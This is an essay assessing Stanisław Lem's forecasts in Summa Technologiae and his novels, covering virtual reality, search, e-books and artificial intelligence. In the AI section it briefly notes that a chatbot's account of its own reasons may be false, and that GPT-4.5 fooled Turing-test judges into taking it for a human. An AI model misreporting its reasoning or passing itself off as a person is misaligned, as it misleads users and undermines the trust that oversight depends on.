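# Stanisław Lem's technological forecasts and how they turned out

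## How Lem arrived at his forecasts

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish novelist and essayist, best known abroad for the novel *Solaris* (1961). In his fiction and in a long treatise called *Summa Technologiae*, he described things that resemble virtual reality, search engines, electronic books, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and synthetic biology. Some admirers therefore call him a prophet, and Lem kept count of his successes. How good his record looks depends on which statements one scores. Many are possibility claims, which state that something can be built but give no date, maker or price. A few are dated forecasts, which can fail because they give a time by which something will exist.

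Lem came from a family of Jewish descent and survived the Nazi occupation of Poland with forged identity papers. According to *The Art of Conjecturing* in The New Inquiry, he wrote in the late 1940s for a scientific newsletter that the authorities penalised because he had criticised Lysenkoism, the doctrine that briefly replaced Darwinian theory in the Soviet bloc. The earliest relevant books are *The Magellanic Cloud* (1955), a novel of space travel set in the thirty-second century; *Dialogues* (1957), a set of philosophical conversations; the novel *Return from the Stars* (1961); and *Summa Technologiae* (1964). Lem reviewed his predictions in two afterwords, "Twenty Years Later" (1982) and "Thirty Years Later" (1991), and returned to them in three essay collections. *The Mystery of the Chinese Room* came out in 1996, *The Megabit Bomb* in 1999 and *The Blink of an Eye* in 2000. The first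 complete English version of *Summa Technologiae* (2013) is Joanna Zylinska's translation of the fourth edition. Zylinska dates that edition to 1974, but Okołowski's *Stanisław Lem* (2003) dates it to 1984. Lem revised the book between editions, so "today" in the English text may mean a date later than 1964.

### Two evolutions

Lem took his vocabulary from cybernetics. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded the field, defined it as the study of control and communication in machines and living beings, as Prisco quotes in *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae portrays a grim and sober singularity*. The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, in which a system registers the result of its last action and adjusts the next one. Negative feedback reduces a disturbance, as a thermostat does, while positive feedback amplifies it. An organism that keeps its temperature steady while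 the weather changes is in homeostasis, and Lem saw all technology as an artificial extension of the same effort to withstand one's surroundings.

If the same concepts apply to animals and machines, their histories may be comparable too. Lem called the history of machines technoevolution and compared it at length with biological evolution. He likened the first birds, feathered lizards that fluttered more than they flew, to the first cars, which were coaches without horses and slower than horse-drawn ones. In his account, a successful design spreads into every available niche, as the car did when it gave rise to the bus, the tank and the bulldozer. A threatened design often grows larger before it dies out, and his examples were the brontosaurs and the last zeppelins of the 1930s. He even compared chrome trim to the peacock's tail, with fashion in the role of sexual selection.

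Wittenberg (2013), in *Indecision and Splendid Excess*, finds Lem persistently ambivalent about how technology and biology are related. He thinks Lem uses biological analogies too seriously, and that the satirical passages in Lem's book undercut that use. He also suspects that the theory of language beneath the argument hinders a fully adequate account of technoevolution. Still, he regards the ambivalence as a strength of the book and possibly its philosophical essence.

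In Lem's defence, he gave the differences between biological and technological evolution more than twice as many pages as the similarities. Biological evolution cannot shut down a faulty organism and redesign it, because every change has to be useful immediately. It works in tepid water with a limited range of elements. An engineer has metals, gases and furnaces, and can abandon a design and start again. Engineers can also learn theory. Inventors built the steam engine before anyone had developed thermodynamics, and trial and error is enough to build a dynamo, but an atomic reactor requires theory.

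Still, Wittenberg has a point wherever Lem bases a forecast on the analogy. Lem thought that an air-cushion vehicle would eventually replace the car, and that a small petrol lawnmower might then survive as its last descendant, like a lizard on a remote island. As of 2026, air-cushion vehicles have not replaced cars. The pattern of rise, spread and decline may well hold for machines, but it can't be used to predict what will replace a given machine, or whether anything will.

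### What nature has already built

Most of the forecasts rest on a simpler argument than the one about zeppelins and brontosaurs. Evolution has produced brains, sense organs and a chemical system of heredity from ordinary matter, so physics allows matter to think, perceive and carry the instructions for copying itself. These functions also don't depend on one particular construction. Lem observed that people fly without imitating the mechanics of bird flight. Engineers need to understand the living original rather than copy it, and they can then go beyond it.

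Lem had two reasons for that last step. The first was that evolution loses good solutions. Humans lack the regenerative powers of amphibians and the constantly renewed teeth of rodents, so the human body does not combine the best designs available. The second was that the laws of nature permit more than nature produces by itself. Typewriters are possible although no star has ever made one, and the same should hold for many things that nobody has thought of yet.

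In *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts*, a written interview with the critic Istvan Csicsery-Ronay (1986), Lem said that promising people they will fly because they will grow wings like angels is different from promising, as the medieval friar Roger Bacon did, that they will fly because they will build suitable machines. He placed the superhuman computer of his own *Golem XIV* with Bacon's machines because, he argued, one could extrapolate it from real successes in computer science.

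The three steps are not equally secure. The first is nearly undeniable, and the second has good precedents, especially flight. The third is an expectation, and Lem conceded that the "technology" of living matter was far superior to human engineering when he wrote. The tools he listed, such as pliers, drills and hammers, each copy only a single gesture of the hand.

Lem also saw the origin of life as a possible threat to his whole argument. If the first cell arose through an extremely unlikely accident, he reasoned, then attempts to engineer very complex systems are futile. He answered that systems with many interacting parts typically organise themselves, and that life is one case of this. He seems to have worried more than he needed to. A rare origin would make life scarce in the universe, but a biologist working with living cells does not have to repeat the accident. Rarity matters more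 for Lem's boldest proposal, information farming, in which new knowledge would grow by an automatic, evolution-like process with no researcher directing it.

When much of *Summa* seemed to have come true, Lem credited this argument. In a 1992 interview, he called the book remarkably successful for that reason. He gave the explanation in "Thirty Years Later", in a passage Prisco quotes. His general assumption had been that life, and the processes biologists study, would become "an inspirational gold mine for future constructors" in everything open to an engineering approach. This explanation of his successful forecasts is plausible, but it is Lem's own, and testing it would require checking how often the same assumption led him wrong.

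### The megabit bomb

Lem derived one of the machines he forecast in *Summa* from the growth of science. He wrote that the number of scientific journals had doubled every fifteen years since the seventeenth century. There were about a hundred thousand at the time of writing, and there would be a million in 2000 if the pace held. The number of scientists was doubling every ten years. At that rate, everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years, and after that each person would have to count as several. Lem concluded that the growth must stop.

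Lem then restated this in the terms of information theory. Science is a channel through which a civilisation receives information about the world, and any channel has a limited capacity. Each new scientist is another line laid in parallel. But more scientists turn up more information, which takes more scientists to handle, and this positive feedback runs on until there are no more candidates. At that point science meets what Lem called an information barrier, or a megabit bomb. (The English translation has "megabyte", but the Polish heading, as the bookseller Woblink lists it, is "Bomba megabitowa".)

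A civilisation at the barrier has to choose what to study, and Lem thought it was bound to choose badly, because nobody knows in advance which research will prove useful. Nobody could have picked out the people who worked on X-rays or penicillin beforehand by how useful their work would be. He compared science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes, in which someone who buys every ticket wins every prize but someone who buys half may win none. Taken literally, this is wrong, because if the prizes were scattered at random, half the tickets would win about five hundred of them, and the chance of winning none would be below one in 2 to the power of 1,000. The comparison works only if discoveries cluster, so that abandoning a whole field can mean losing everything in it, which is probably what Lem had in mind.

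Lem was also alarmed that discoveries were doubling only every thirty years. The number of scientists would grow eightfold in that time, so the number of discoveries per scientist would fall to a quarter of what it had been.

Lem thought an army of artificial researchers would postpone the crisis, but their number could not grow for ever either. To win outright, he argued, a civilisation would have to rebuild science. It might do so with information farming or with "intelligence amplifiers", machines that would at first help scientists and soon surpass them. It might also settle for a draw and seal itself off from the rest of the universe in an artificial environment. He proposed ariadnology, the study of how to navigate existing knowledge, in response to the same glut of information. Wojewoda (2018), in *Człowiek w fantomatycznym świecie*, stresses that results get lost among similar ones,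 that specialists drift apart into separate formal languages, and that Lem sees no way out except to automate theory-making. Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014) draws the uncomfortable conclusion that people could keep control of their fate only by handing it to minds they do not fully understand.

Lem's reasoning is impressive. He began with a shortage and asked what could relieve it, rather than beginning with a thinking machine and looking for a use for it. His numbers are weaker. A hundred thousand journals in 1964, doubling every fifteen years, would become about 530,000 by 2000, roughly half of Lem's million. To reach a million, the initial count would have to date from about 1950. The fifty-year figure is worse. For a population of some 3.3 billion to consist entirely of scientists after five doublings, there would have to have been about a hundred million scientists at the start,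 and there were far fewer.

Lem called everything he had to say about remedies pure fiction. He exempted only his prediction that the growth curve would bend in thirty to seventy years, which means between 1994 and 2034 if counted from 1964. This is one of his rare dated forecasts, but only the dates could prove wrong, because any exponential curve on a finite planet eventually bends.

### What could happen and what would

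Lem knew that forecasts tied to dates tend to go badly wrong, and he opened *Summa* with examples. In 1948 the British physicist Patrick Blackett predicted that nuclear weapons would stay in the kiloton range up to 1960 because nothing would be worth a bigger bomb. Around 1955 experts thought that power from hydrogen fusion was near, but by the time Lem wrote, the estimates had slipped to the 1990s or later. He blamed such failures partly on inventions that surprise even specialists, and partly on the habit of extending the present in a straight line, which led people in the nineteenth century to picture a world full of balloons. Konior's *Existential Technologies* cites Lem's joke that a caveman asked about the technology of the future would expect huge, magnificently hewn stones. Lem also blamed the storyteller's wish for an ending. A thinker of the 1930s, told that two hostile blocs would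 each be able to annihilate the other by 1960, would have predicted total war or total disarmament, not the long stalemate that followed.

In a short commentary on his official site, Lem.pl, Lem said that *Summa* described only what could happen, not what would, because he had no influence over how technology developed. He compared the book to a guidebook for climbers in the Alps, whose author does not claim that every climber must reach every peak.

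Lem had little respect for professional futurologists, who did undertake to say what would happen. He described himself to Csicsery-Ronay as an "unwitting futurologist" who had been at work before the gold rush, and he mocked the RAND Corporation, the American research institute, for producing hundreds of scenarios, none of which included the rise of militant Islam. In his satirical novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), the delegates have submitted too many papers to read out, so they debate by number. The science-fiction writer Marek Oramus retells the scene in an interview with Culture.pl. When one speaker arrives at 22, the hero looks it up in the index and finds that it stands for a planetary catastrophe. Oramus also reports that Lem compared futurology to firing a machine gun in a china shop, where you never know what you will hit.

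*Summa*, at least in its revised form, discusses Blackett's book, Pierre de Latil's *Thinking by Machine* and a novel by the Englishman Olaf Stapledon. Oramus therefore somewhat overstates Lem's isolation in saying that he wrote it with practically no access to Western material. Oramus considers this a blessing, because Lem had to invent everything himself. Lem seems to have lacked Western futurology in particular, which was hardly a profession yet.

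The Lem scholar Peter Swirski argues in *The Cassandra Syndrome, or How Not to Be a Prophet* (2022) that anyone who wants a reputation for foresight should publish a list of unambiguous predictions with deadlines. To show how easy it is to make safer predictions, he predicts that humans will have explored all the planets of the solar system within a million years. His criticism is fair to anyone who presents *Summa* as a book of prophecies, but less fair to claims about what is possible. A claim that something can be built is worth making when well-informed people deny it, and Lem recalled very intelligent people laughing at his ideas as fairy tales. Such a claim can also be refuted by a proof that some law of physics rules the thing out.

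The argument from nature cannot provide a date. The existence of brains shows that thinking matter is possible, but not how long engineers will need to build it. When Lem did predict when a technology would arrive, his dates were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. He admitted on Lem.pl that he had been wrong to assume that artificial intelligence would come soon. In *The Magellanic Cloud*, people invent the trion, a crystal that stores text and images, in the twenty-seventh century, but Swirski points out that compact discs reached the shops less than thirty years after the novel.

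Lem's method also gives no way to predict who will pay for a technology. The hero of *Summa* is a Constructor, a perfectly rational being with no budget or shareholders. Lem acknowledged that he had not considered whether investors would put large sums into biotechnology. He had also left out how people with bad intentions would use it. In an essay on *Summa*, Paweł Frelik calls the omission severe. He argues that the book ignores the social, economic and political setting of science, which he finds strange because Lem dealt with politics in most of his other writings.

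## Virtual reality, search engines and electronic books

### The phantomatic machine

Oramus told Culture.pl that, from today's viewpoint, he found the part of *Summa* on phantomatics especially impressive. Phantomatics is Lem's name for machine-made experience that its subject cannot tell from reality. Lem introduces it with a thought experiment, which he warns is not yet phantomatics. A man sits on a veranda, looks at the garden and smells a rose, while engineers record the impulses in all his sensory nerves. They then lay him in a tepid bath in a dark room and play the recordings back. He sees the sky, the rose and children on the grass. But if he tries to grab the railing, his hand closes on air, because the recording can't respond to him. Lem compares him to a newcomer at the theatre who shouts to Romeo not to kill himself. Science-fiction writers had already imagined electrodes that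 would take people to the Sahara or Mars. Lem thought they had only changed how the audience was connected to the show, and that a wrap-around cinema with smells would do about as well.

Phantomatics requires signals to travel both ways between the brain and the machine, which is why Lem called it a "feedback art". The machine reads the impulses that the brain sends to the muscles and alters what the senses receive to match. If a visitor to a pharaoh's throne room turns his head, the machine has to detect the command to his neck muscles and shift the picture to show the back of the room. Nobody could write a program that lists everything he might do, so the machine stores facts about ancient Egypt and generates the scene as needed. The courtiers must also talk and act with some independence. Dreams encouraged Lem to think this was possible, since in them a single brain can supply a whole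 crowd of speakers.

Lem also required that the invented world have no "exits" into the real one. A man who rents a castle and hires actors to treat him as the king of France gets responses, but he can leave, so Lem refused to count this even as basic phantomatics. To show how the exits might disappear, he describes a customer who takes a simulated trip to the Rockies. An assistant removes the electrodes and says goodbye, but this is part of the program, and the customer walks out into a street where houses are collapsing and Martians are landing. Then the Martians vanish, a technician politely explains what happened, and the customer goes home to bed. In the morning he finds that an old wartime shell has destroyed his office, so he may still be in the simulation.

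Lem suggests that a person can test whether he is in a virtual reality by doing a hundred squats. The machine controls his nerves but not the chemistry of his blood, so if he never tires, the experience is an illusion. The builders could defeat this test by letting him use his muscles or by adding carbon dioxide to his air to make him pant. Private knowledge gives a better test. If a drawer in his desk sticks and nobody else knows about it, a drawer that slides open exposes the illusion, although he would be unsure again if his wife said that a carpenter had come that morning. He might also seek out a famous philosopher, since imitating a first-rate mind takes a far more complex machine than simulating a Martian landing. But if he confides in a friend, he may be giving the machine useful information. Lem concluded that a person can find it highly probable that he is in the real world, but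 can never be certain.

All of this is peripheral phantomatics, in which the machine supplies facts through the senses or sensory nerves and leaves the subject to interpret them. Central phantomatics would stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Lem based the idea on an experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats with an electrode in the brain pressed a pedal to stimulate themselves, in some cases eight thousand times an hour. He classed central phantomatics with drugs and alcohol and denied that it could be an art. He used a separate word, cerebromatics, for altering the brain itself to give someone a new talent or belief.

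These distinctions limit what the peripheral machine can do. A bank clerk who orders a few hours as Napoleon will see Napoleon's face in the mirror, but he cannot speak French to his marshals unless he already knows it. A would-be poet can receive the Nobel Prize but cannot write the poems. A built-in censor would have the same limit. It could stop a vision at the first act of violence, which would rule out *Hamlet*, but it could not tell whether a customer who asked for a flogging wanted religious martyrdom or was a masochist.

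Lem inferred that phantomatics would mainly be entertainment, because its customers could not play a serious part. He soon listed other uses, including training pilots and surgeons, testing future astronauts and giving many blind people visual experience, and concluded that entertainment might be marginal. He deserves little credit for a forecast that covers both outcomes.

### Kołakowski's review and Lem's reply

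The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski reviewed *Summa* in the Polish monthly *Twórczość* in 1964, under the title "Information and Utopia". According to Livingston's *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back* (1996), Kołakowski accused Lem of basic philosophical errors and of confusing fairy tales with information. He called his criticisms decisive and thought Lem's main failing was to miss the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's point that the findings of modern science have no implications for truly philosophical questions.

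Lem answered in 1991 with "Thirty Years Later". Virtual reality machines were on sale by then, and he quoted *Summa* at length to show that he had described the technology long before its current enthusiasts. He wrote that a simulated helicopter flight to Seattle was so vivid that a passenger might need a real airsickness bag, and asked whether this was not enough to prove him right. In *Summa*, an assistant removes the customer's electrodes, and Lem added that in 1991 it would be a helmet.

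The airsickness bag is poor evidence of a convincing illusion. A common explanation of simulator sickness is that the eyes detect movement while the organs of balance detect none. If so, a passenger may feel ill because the illusion is incomplete.

Lem admitted that the machine had to simplify the scene to keep up with a user's data glove, which tracks the hand with sensors. The simplification was so drastic that anyone could see the scene was artificial. He expected progress like that of high-resolution television to solve this. He also conceded that he had been too optimistic about simulating conversation.

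### Livingston's four theses

Livingston agrees with Lem that Kołakowski overreached. With logic and the analysis of meanings, a philosopher can check whether a scenario is coherent. Whether anyone can build the thing is an empirical matter, on which philosophers have no special authority. But Kołakowski's mistake does not make Lem right. *Summa* contains no single thesis about phantomatics that a helicopter simulator could confirm, so Livingston sets out several that Lem might have meant:

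- **T1:** A machine that produces a perfect perceptual illusion is logically possible. "Perfect" means that the subject cannot recognise the artificial origin of the sensations.
- **T2:** Such an illusion is also compatible with physics, biology and the rest of science, and one day human technology will be able to produce it.
- **T3:** The perfect illusion is possible in the same sense, but technology will one day produce approximations of it for some experiences only, such as the sight and sound of things other than people.
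- **T4:** T3 was an original prediction, and events have now almost confirmed it.

No device can confirm T1, because it concerns only whether the idea contradicts itself. Confirming T2 would require a working example of the perfect machine, and the equipment of the 1990s was nothing like that. It could at best support the modest half of T3, which Livingston complains isn't very exciting. If what users feel with their hands contradicts what they see, and there is nobody to talk to, they never lose track of reality and have no reason to wonder whether the session has really ended. Livingston points out that Lem switches between the theses, claiming that events have confirmed his forecast and then admitting that "phantomatic abduction" is still only a possibility.

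The confusion over whether virtual reality counts as phantomatics goes back to *Summa Technologiae*. Lem defined phantomatics both by a two-way link between the person and the artificial world and by the lack of any exit from that world. A virtual reality headset meets the first condition but not the second, because the wearer can take it off.

Livingston is less fair when he contrasts the helmet, which works through the eyes and ears, with Lem's earlier idea of stimulating the nerves directly, because Lem had described both. The closest thing to a headset in *Summa* is the "anti-eye", a pair of elaborate spectacles that break an image into as many elements as the retina has rods and cones and can play a recording back into the eye. Lem thought a fully developed phantomat would need something better.

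Livingston also doubts that a perfect illusion is psychologically possible, because what people recognise depends on what they already know. He imagines four people walking into the same room. One sees a black box, another takes it for an amplifier and a third recognises a CD player. The fourth recognises John's old CD player, with the scratch that little Tommy made. A generic CD player would fool the first three, but the machine would have to include the scratch to fool the fourth.

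Livingston argues that if a visitor wrongly believes John's player is scratched, the machine must show the visitor a scratch that does not exist. To do so in general, it would need an accurate model of all the visitor's relevant beliefs. That amounts to mind-reading, which Livingston considers scientifically impossible, so he concludes that T2 and T3 are both untenable.

That last argument seems to fail. At John's real house, the visitor would see a player without a scratch. He would suppose that he had misremembered or that John had bought a new one, not that he was inside a machine. Reality does not adapt to people's beliefs, so a convincing imitation need not either. It only has to keep surprises about as rare as they are in ordinary life. Lem's stuck drawer is much the same case as the scratched CD player, and he had already recognized that the man's wife might have called in a carpenter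 to fix it.

A weaker version of the objection still holds. To simulate a customer's own home, the builders would have to record a huge number of details, and they would soon run out of excuses for repeated mistakes. A coral reef that the customer had never visited would be much easier to simulate.

### Headsets and brain interfaces today

Current headsets meet the less demanding half of T3 without the allowances Livingston made. They show detailed stereoscopic scenes, track the head and hands, and redraw the view quickly enough for a wearer to look behind him in the throne room. Software can also let the courtiers converse without a script, so the restriction to things other than people is out of date.

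T2 remains unconfirmed. Headsets serve the eyes and ears, but most give the hands little beyond vibration, and they don't reproduce the weight of a sword or the taste of a meal. Most also show the whole image at one fixed optical distance. Lem argued in 1964 that a perfect imitation must leave the eye free to refocus, because the effort of changing the lens's shape to focus on near or far objects helps the brain judge distance.

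Brain interfaces connect directly to the nervous system, as Lem imagined, but they are far from producing the illusion he described. Experimental implants let some paralysed people move a cursor or a robotic arm by reading activity in the brain, a limited version of Lem's outgoing channel. For sensory input, cochlear implants help many deaf people follow speech, but implants in the visual cortex have mostly produced simple patterns of light. Lem expected vision to be especially hard. He compared the optic nerve to a cable with many strands, and considered reaching the visual cortex through the back of the head with beams no wider than a neuron, a solution he called "a little desperate". No existing interface carries the full range of signals in both directions.

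Lem wrote that a "phantomatic" (virtual) world could never hold more than one real person, just as two people cannot meet in the same dream. People with headsets now routinely meet in such worlds. Lem relied too much on the comparison with dreams, since two machines can be connected by cable, unlike two brains. His worry that the user would be alone still makes sense when the user cannot check whether the other people are real.

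Lem was also wary of what the technology would do to people. He expected psychiatrists to see patients who feared that they were trapped in a vision, and murderers to plead that they had thought they were in one. Paziński observes in *Lematrix* that virtual reality usually has a dark side in Lem's fiction. But Lem did not expect a whole civilisation to vanish into it, because even if automatic devices fed everyone, nobody would have children, and the first generation to be connected would be the last. On his website, he related virtual reality to Bishop Berkeley's doctrine that to be is to be perceived. The comparison suits a virtual reality customer's predicament better than it suits Lem's own philosophy, because Lem, as Livingston notes, insisted that matter exists whether or not anyone perceives it.

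### Ariadnology and web search

Lem named ariadnology, his proposed guide to existing knowledge, after Ariadne, whose thread led Theseus out of the labyrinth in Greek myth. In her introduction to *Summa*, Zylinska calls this the theory of search engines. That description is generous, because Lem's definition states a task but no method. It leaves open whether the guide is a librarian, a catalogue or a machine, how people would query it, and how it would choose among the answers. The inventors of web search had to solve those problems. A search engine collects pages, indexes their contents and ranks the matches, using clues such as the links between pages.

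*Summa* better explains why the task is hard. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had pointed out that a random process can produce any formula. A butterfly could beat out the binomial theorem in Morse code by accident, and the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air form it in binary several hundred thousand times a second. Lem accepted the calculation but noted that these truths are worth nothing until someone picks them out from billions of meaningless results.

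Useful ideas can also get lost among sensible ones. Lem compared mathematics to a mad tailor who fills a warehouse with clothes without knowing whom they will fit. Arthur Cayley's matrix calculus lay there for decades until, in Lem's telling, Werner Heisenberg noticed that it suited quantum mechanics. The true story is an even better argument for ariadnology, because Heisenberg worked out his rules of multiplication without knowing about matrices, and it was his colleague Max Born who recognised them as matrix multiplication.

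Lem also distinguished a message's improbability from its truth. News that the stars are made of Emmental cheese contains a great deal of information in the engineer's sense, because it is so unlikely, but nobody learns anything about the stars from it. He added that information always requires a recipient. Search engines can tailor results to the recipient fairly well by using their language, location and earlier searches. Judging truth is harder for them, because a page can match a query and attract many links and still be wrong.

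AI research assistants are closer to Lem's metaphor than a list of links is. A user can ask a question in ordinary language, and the assistant searches, reads what it finds and writes an answer with references. This partly relieves the shortage of readers that underlies Lem's information barrier. The problem of the cheese stars remains, because an assistant can repeat a false source or cite a page that does not support its claim. Lem correctly foresaw that finding things would become a discipline of its own, but others worked out how to do it.

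### Crystal books and planetary networks

Nine years before *Summa*, Lem's *The Magellanic Cloud* described a way to retrieve documents. Its trion crystals store book pages, photographs, maps and tables as changes in their structure, and they can also hold voices, music and even scents. People call the central Trion Library on a pocket receiver, name a work and see it on a screen almost at once. Gliński's *Lem, the Prophet* treats this as a forecast of the internet and Google.

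The comparison with the internet is reasonable for remote access, and Lem was right that one medium would hold text, pictures and sound, but the scents he also predicted have not followed. The comparison with Google is weaker. A reader who can name a work needs it delivered, whereas people mostly use a search engine when they don't know which page has the answer. The Trion Library is also a central collection, while the web has no centre and lets its readers publish.

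In *Dialogues*, Lem expected information machines and memory banks to accumulate and join into national, continental and finally "planetary computer nets". The book first appeared in 1957, but SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* records an expanded version in 1971, two years after the American ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, began to link computers. The forecast would be remarkable if it was in the original text, but if Lem added it in 1971, he was extending a trend that was already visible.

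Lem described an electronic reader in *Return from the Stars*. Its hero, the astronaut Hal Bregg, comes back to Earth after 127 years and visits a bookshop that has no paper books. The books are crystals, which customers can read on an opton. This device resembles a book with a single page, and a touch brings up the next page of text. Most people prefer lectons, which read aloud in the voice and at the speed the listener chooses. Bregg leaves with about three hundred titles in one pocket. People in the novel also use Infor, an enquiry service that answers by voice, much as today's voice assistants do.

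The opton is very close to an e-reader, and the lecton to an audiobook or a text-to-speech program. In this novel, Lem did not predict how people would buy the books. Bregg gets his crystals in a shop, whereas readers now download e-books, much as the characters of the earlier novel *The Magellanic Cloud* received their texts over the air.

In Bregg's world, publishers gave up printing almost everything nearly half a century before his return, and only a few scientific works still appear in print. Nothing like this has happened so far. In the United States and Britain, publishers still earn several times as much from printed books as from e-books. Audiobooks have grown faster than e-books in recent years, which slightly supports Lem's guess that people would rather listen than read.

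The novel's timetable is loose, but its dates have not yet passed. If Bregg left no earlier than 1961, when the book appeared, he would have returned no earlier than 2088, and the printing of books would have ended no earlier than about 2040.

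## Artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology

### The intelligence amplifier

Lem called the technology of artificial intelligence "intellectronics". Its central machine in *Summa* is the intelligence amplifier, an idea he took from Ashby. He compared it to a crane, which multiplies its driver's strength perhaps a hundredfold, and reckoned that a machine that did the same for an ordinary mind would have an IQ of 10,000. The number means little, because IQ scores rank people against one another and do not measure a quantity that can be multiplied.

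Lem was more careful about the difficulty of building such a machine. A designer who writes out a machine's whole plan of action also fixes the limits of its intelligence. This seems to imply that nobody can design a mind better than his own, but a machine designed this way can still outperform its designers at some tasks. Engineers wrote most of the rules of the chess computer Deep Blue by hand, and in 1997 it beat the world champion, which none of them could have done. Lem had correctly predicted that a machine would one day beat every human player. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and nobody has managed to write down the rules for most of what people call thinking.

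Lem proposed building the amplifier without a theory of how it worked. He compared it to an engineer who jumps across a ditch without first measuring gravity and the strength of his muscles. The engineer's nervous system does the mathematics, although he could not write down the equations. The amplifier would likewise be a "black box", whose makers know what goes in and what comes out but cannot state the rules that connect them. As an example, Lem described an aquarium of ciliates, single-celled organisms that had swallowed powdered iron with their food. The input was a magnetic field that steered the ciliates, and the output was their movements, so the makers did not need to understand how a ciliate works.

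Lem admitted that such experiments had produced no breakthrough. He had more hope for the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network, whose randomly connected elements learned to recognise digits and letters. He also argued that a device which works "more or less" well would model the mind better than one that reasons strictly from logical premises, because evolution had produced the approximate kind first.

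In *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, Brown (2026) credits these passages with anticipating deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. Lem did favor the approach that later succeeded, at a time when hand-written rules looked more promising. The date of the passages is less certain than Brown assumes. The chapter on perceptrons in the English *Summa* also discusses Oleg Tikhomirov's studies of chess players' eye movements, which appeared around 1966, so Lem wrote at least part of the chapter after the first edition.

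Today's language models are black boxes in much the sense Lem meant. Engineers write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers in tiny steps until the network is good at predicting the next piece of a text. Further training rewards answers that people approve of or that pass automatic tests. Nobody writes the rules by which the finished model translates a poem or finds a bug in a program, and researchers have only partly worked them out.

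Language models differ from Lem's black box in several ways. Lem thought that a black box could not have an algorithm, and he looked to colloids and living cells for a way to make one. A language model runs on ordinary digital chips, and its owners can read every number in it, though they can't explain what the numbers mean together. Lem also wanted an intelligence amplifier that would not put anything into words, whereas current models learned from human writing, and the strongest work through hard problems in sentences. He warned that nobody could question a black box about the consequences of its decisions, but users can question a chatbot at every step, although its account of its reasons may be false.

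### Conversation and genius

Lem knew Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether an examiner can tell it from a person in conversation. In *Summa* he imagined giving the test to a "cosmic gramophone" that holds a hundred trillion recorded answers and understands none of them. The examiner tells it a joke and it laughs. Later he asks it to retell the joke in its own words, and it fails because the right reply depends on what came before. The designer would have to record whole conversations instead of answers. With only a thousand possible remarks at each turn, there are 10 to the power of 30 possible ten-turn conversations, more than any library could hold.

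In Lem's thought experiment, a designer gives a machine a memory, then the ability to recognise the same question in different wordings, and after ten thousand models he has an ordinary intelligent machine. Lem asked which model was the first to be conscious. He thought the question had no exact answer, since consciousness would come by degrees.

Given this argument, it is odd that Lem expected ordinary conversation to be fairly easy for machines. Livingston reports that he had assumed only genius would be hard to imitate, because most people say predictable things. He took this back in "Thirty Years Later", since no machine of 1991 could pass for a competent speaker. He later admitted that he had expected artificial intelligence too soon, but he was perhaps too hard on himself, because *Summa* allows cybernetics "another hundred or even thousand years" to catch up with evolution.

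The concession was right about 1991, but the original forecast looks better now. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then decide which was the person. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of trials when the researchers had told it to play a particular sort of character, and in only 36 per cent when they had not. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent. Lem had thought a machine could fake this kind of small talk with a stranger, though an expert with an hour would be harder to fool.

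Results that would make a human mathematician famous soon followed. In November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, came the same month. Lem had the order right, if mathematics can stand for genius, but the gap was under two years. His suggested way to find out whether the world is real, visiting a great mind, would therefore no longer tell a person much.

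Lem was more worried about what people would do with a machine's discoveries. He thought a machine's theory of society would contain so many variables that no human could hold it in mind. He recalled the tale of a king who asks a sage for knowledge and receives a library on a train of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few large books, and finds each version too long. Simplifying the machine's theory would lose part of it and might still leave too much for a person to grasp. Checking it with a second machine would not help if the two disagreed.

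Lem overlooked that in mathematics, people can use a computer to confirm that a proof is correct before they understand it. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Nobody has such a checker for an economic plan, which was Lem's own example, and checking a proof in Lean doesn't give people an understanding of it. In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal complained that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for understanding.

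One of Lem's predictions about AI has failed more clearly. He was sure that engineers would be able to copy a human mind but that none would bother, just as physicists can turn mercury into gold but have no reason to. Nobody has copied a mind, but companies have worked hard on machines that seem like people, and many customers want a companion to talk to. Lem considered what industry and science would need from a thinking machine but overlooked the demand from lonely people.

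### The electronic poet and the forged Dostoevsky

Lem's fiction anticipates today's language models more closely than his treatise does. In a story from *The Cyberiad* (1965), the robot inventor Trurl builds a machine that writes poetry. Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, explain that in the story a poet's mind is a program written by civilisation, so Trurl must feed the machine the history of civilisation. The machine produces gibberish at first, but later surpasses every living poet. It keeps producing masterpieces after people have had enough of them, and because nobody can stop it, they move it to a dark corner of the universe.

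Training a model on a large part of what people have written is a modest version of Trurl's plan, and early language models produced gibberish, as his machine did at first. Krzanowski and Polak conclude that human art will keep a unique place. In 2021 they also thought that news of computer-written poetry served more to excite the public and funding bodies than to report technical progress. That judgement now looks wrong, but their question about what such art is for is still relevant. Lem's poet becomes a nuisance because it writes so much, and the high quality of its poems makes matters worse.

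Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude* (1973) contains introductions to books that do not exist. One of them, "A History of Bitic Literature", introduces a five-volume survey of writing by machines, supposedly in its second edition in 2009. The most famous work in the survey is *The Girl*, a Russian novel in the style of Dostoevsky. A group of computers assigned to translate his collected works into English writes it during a rest period. An expert who receives the typescript has no doubt that it is authentic, although he knows that Dostoevsky wrote no such book.

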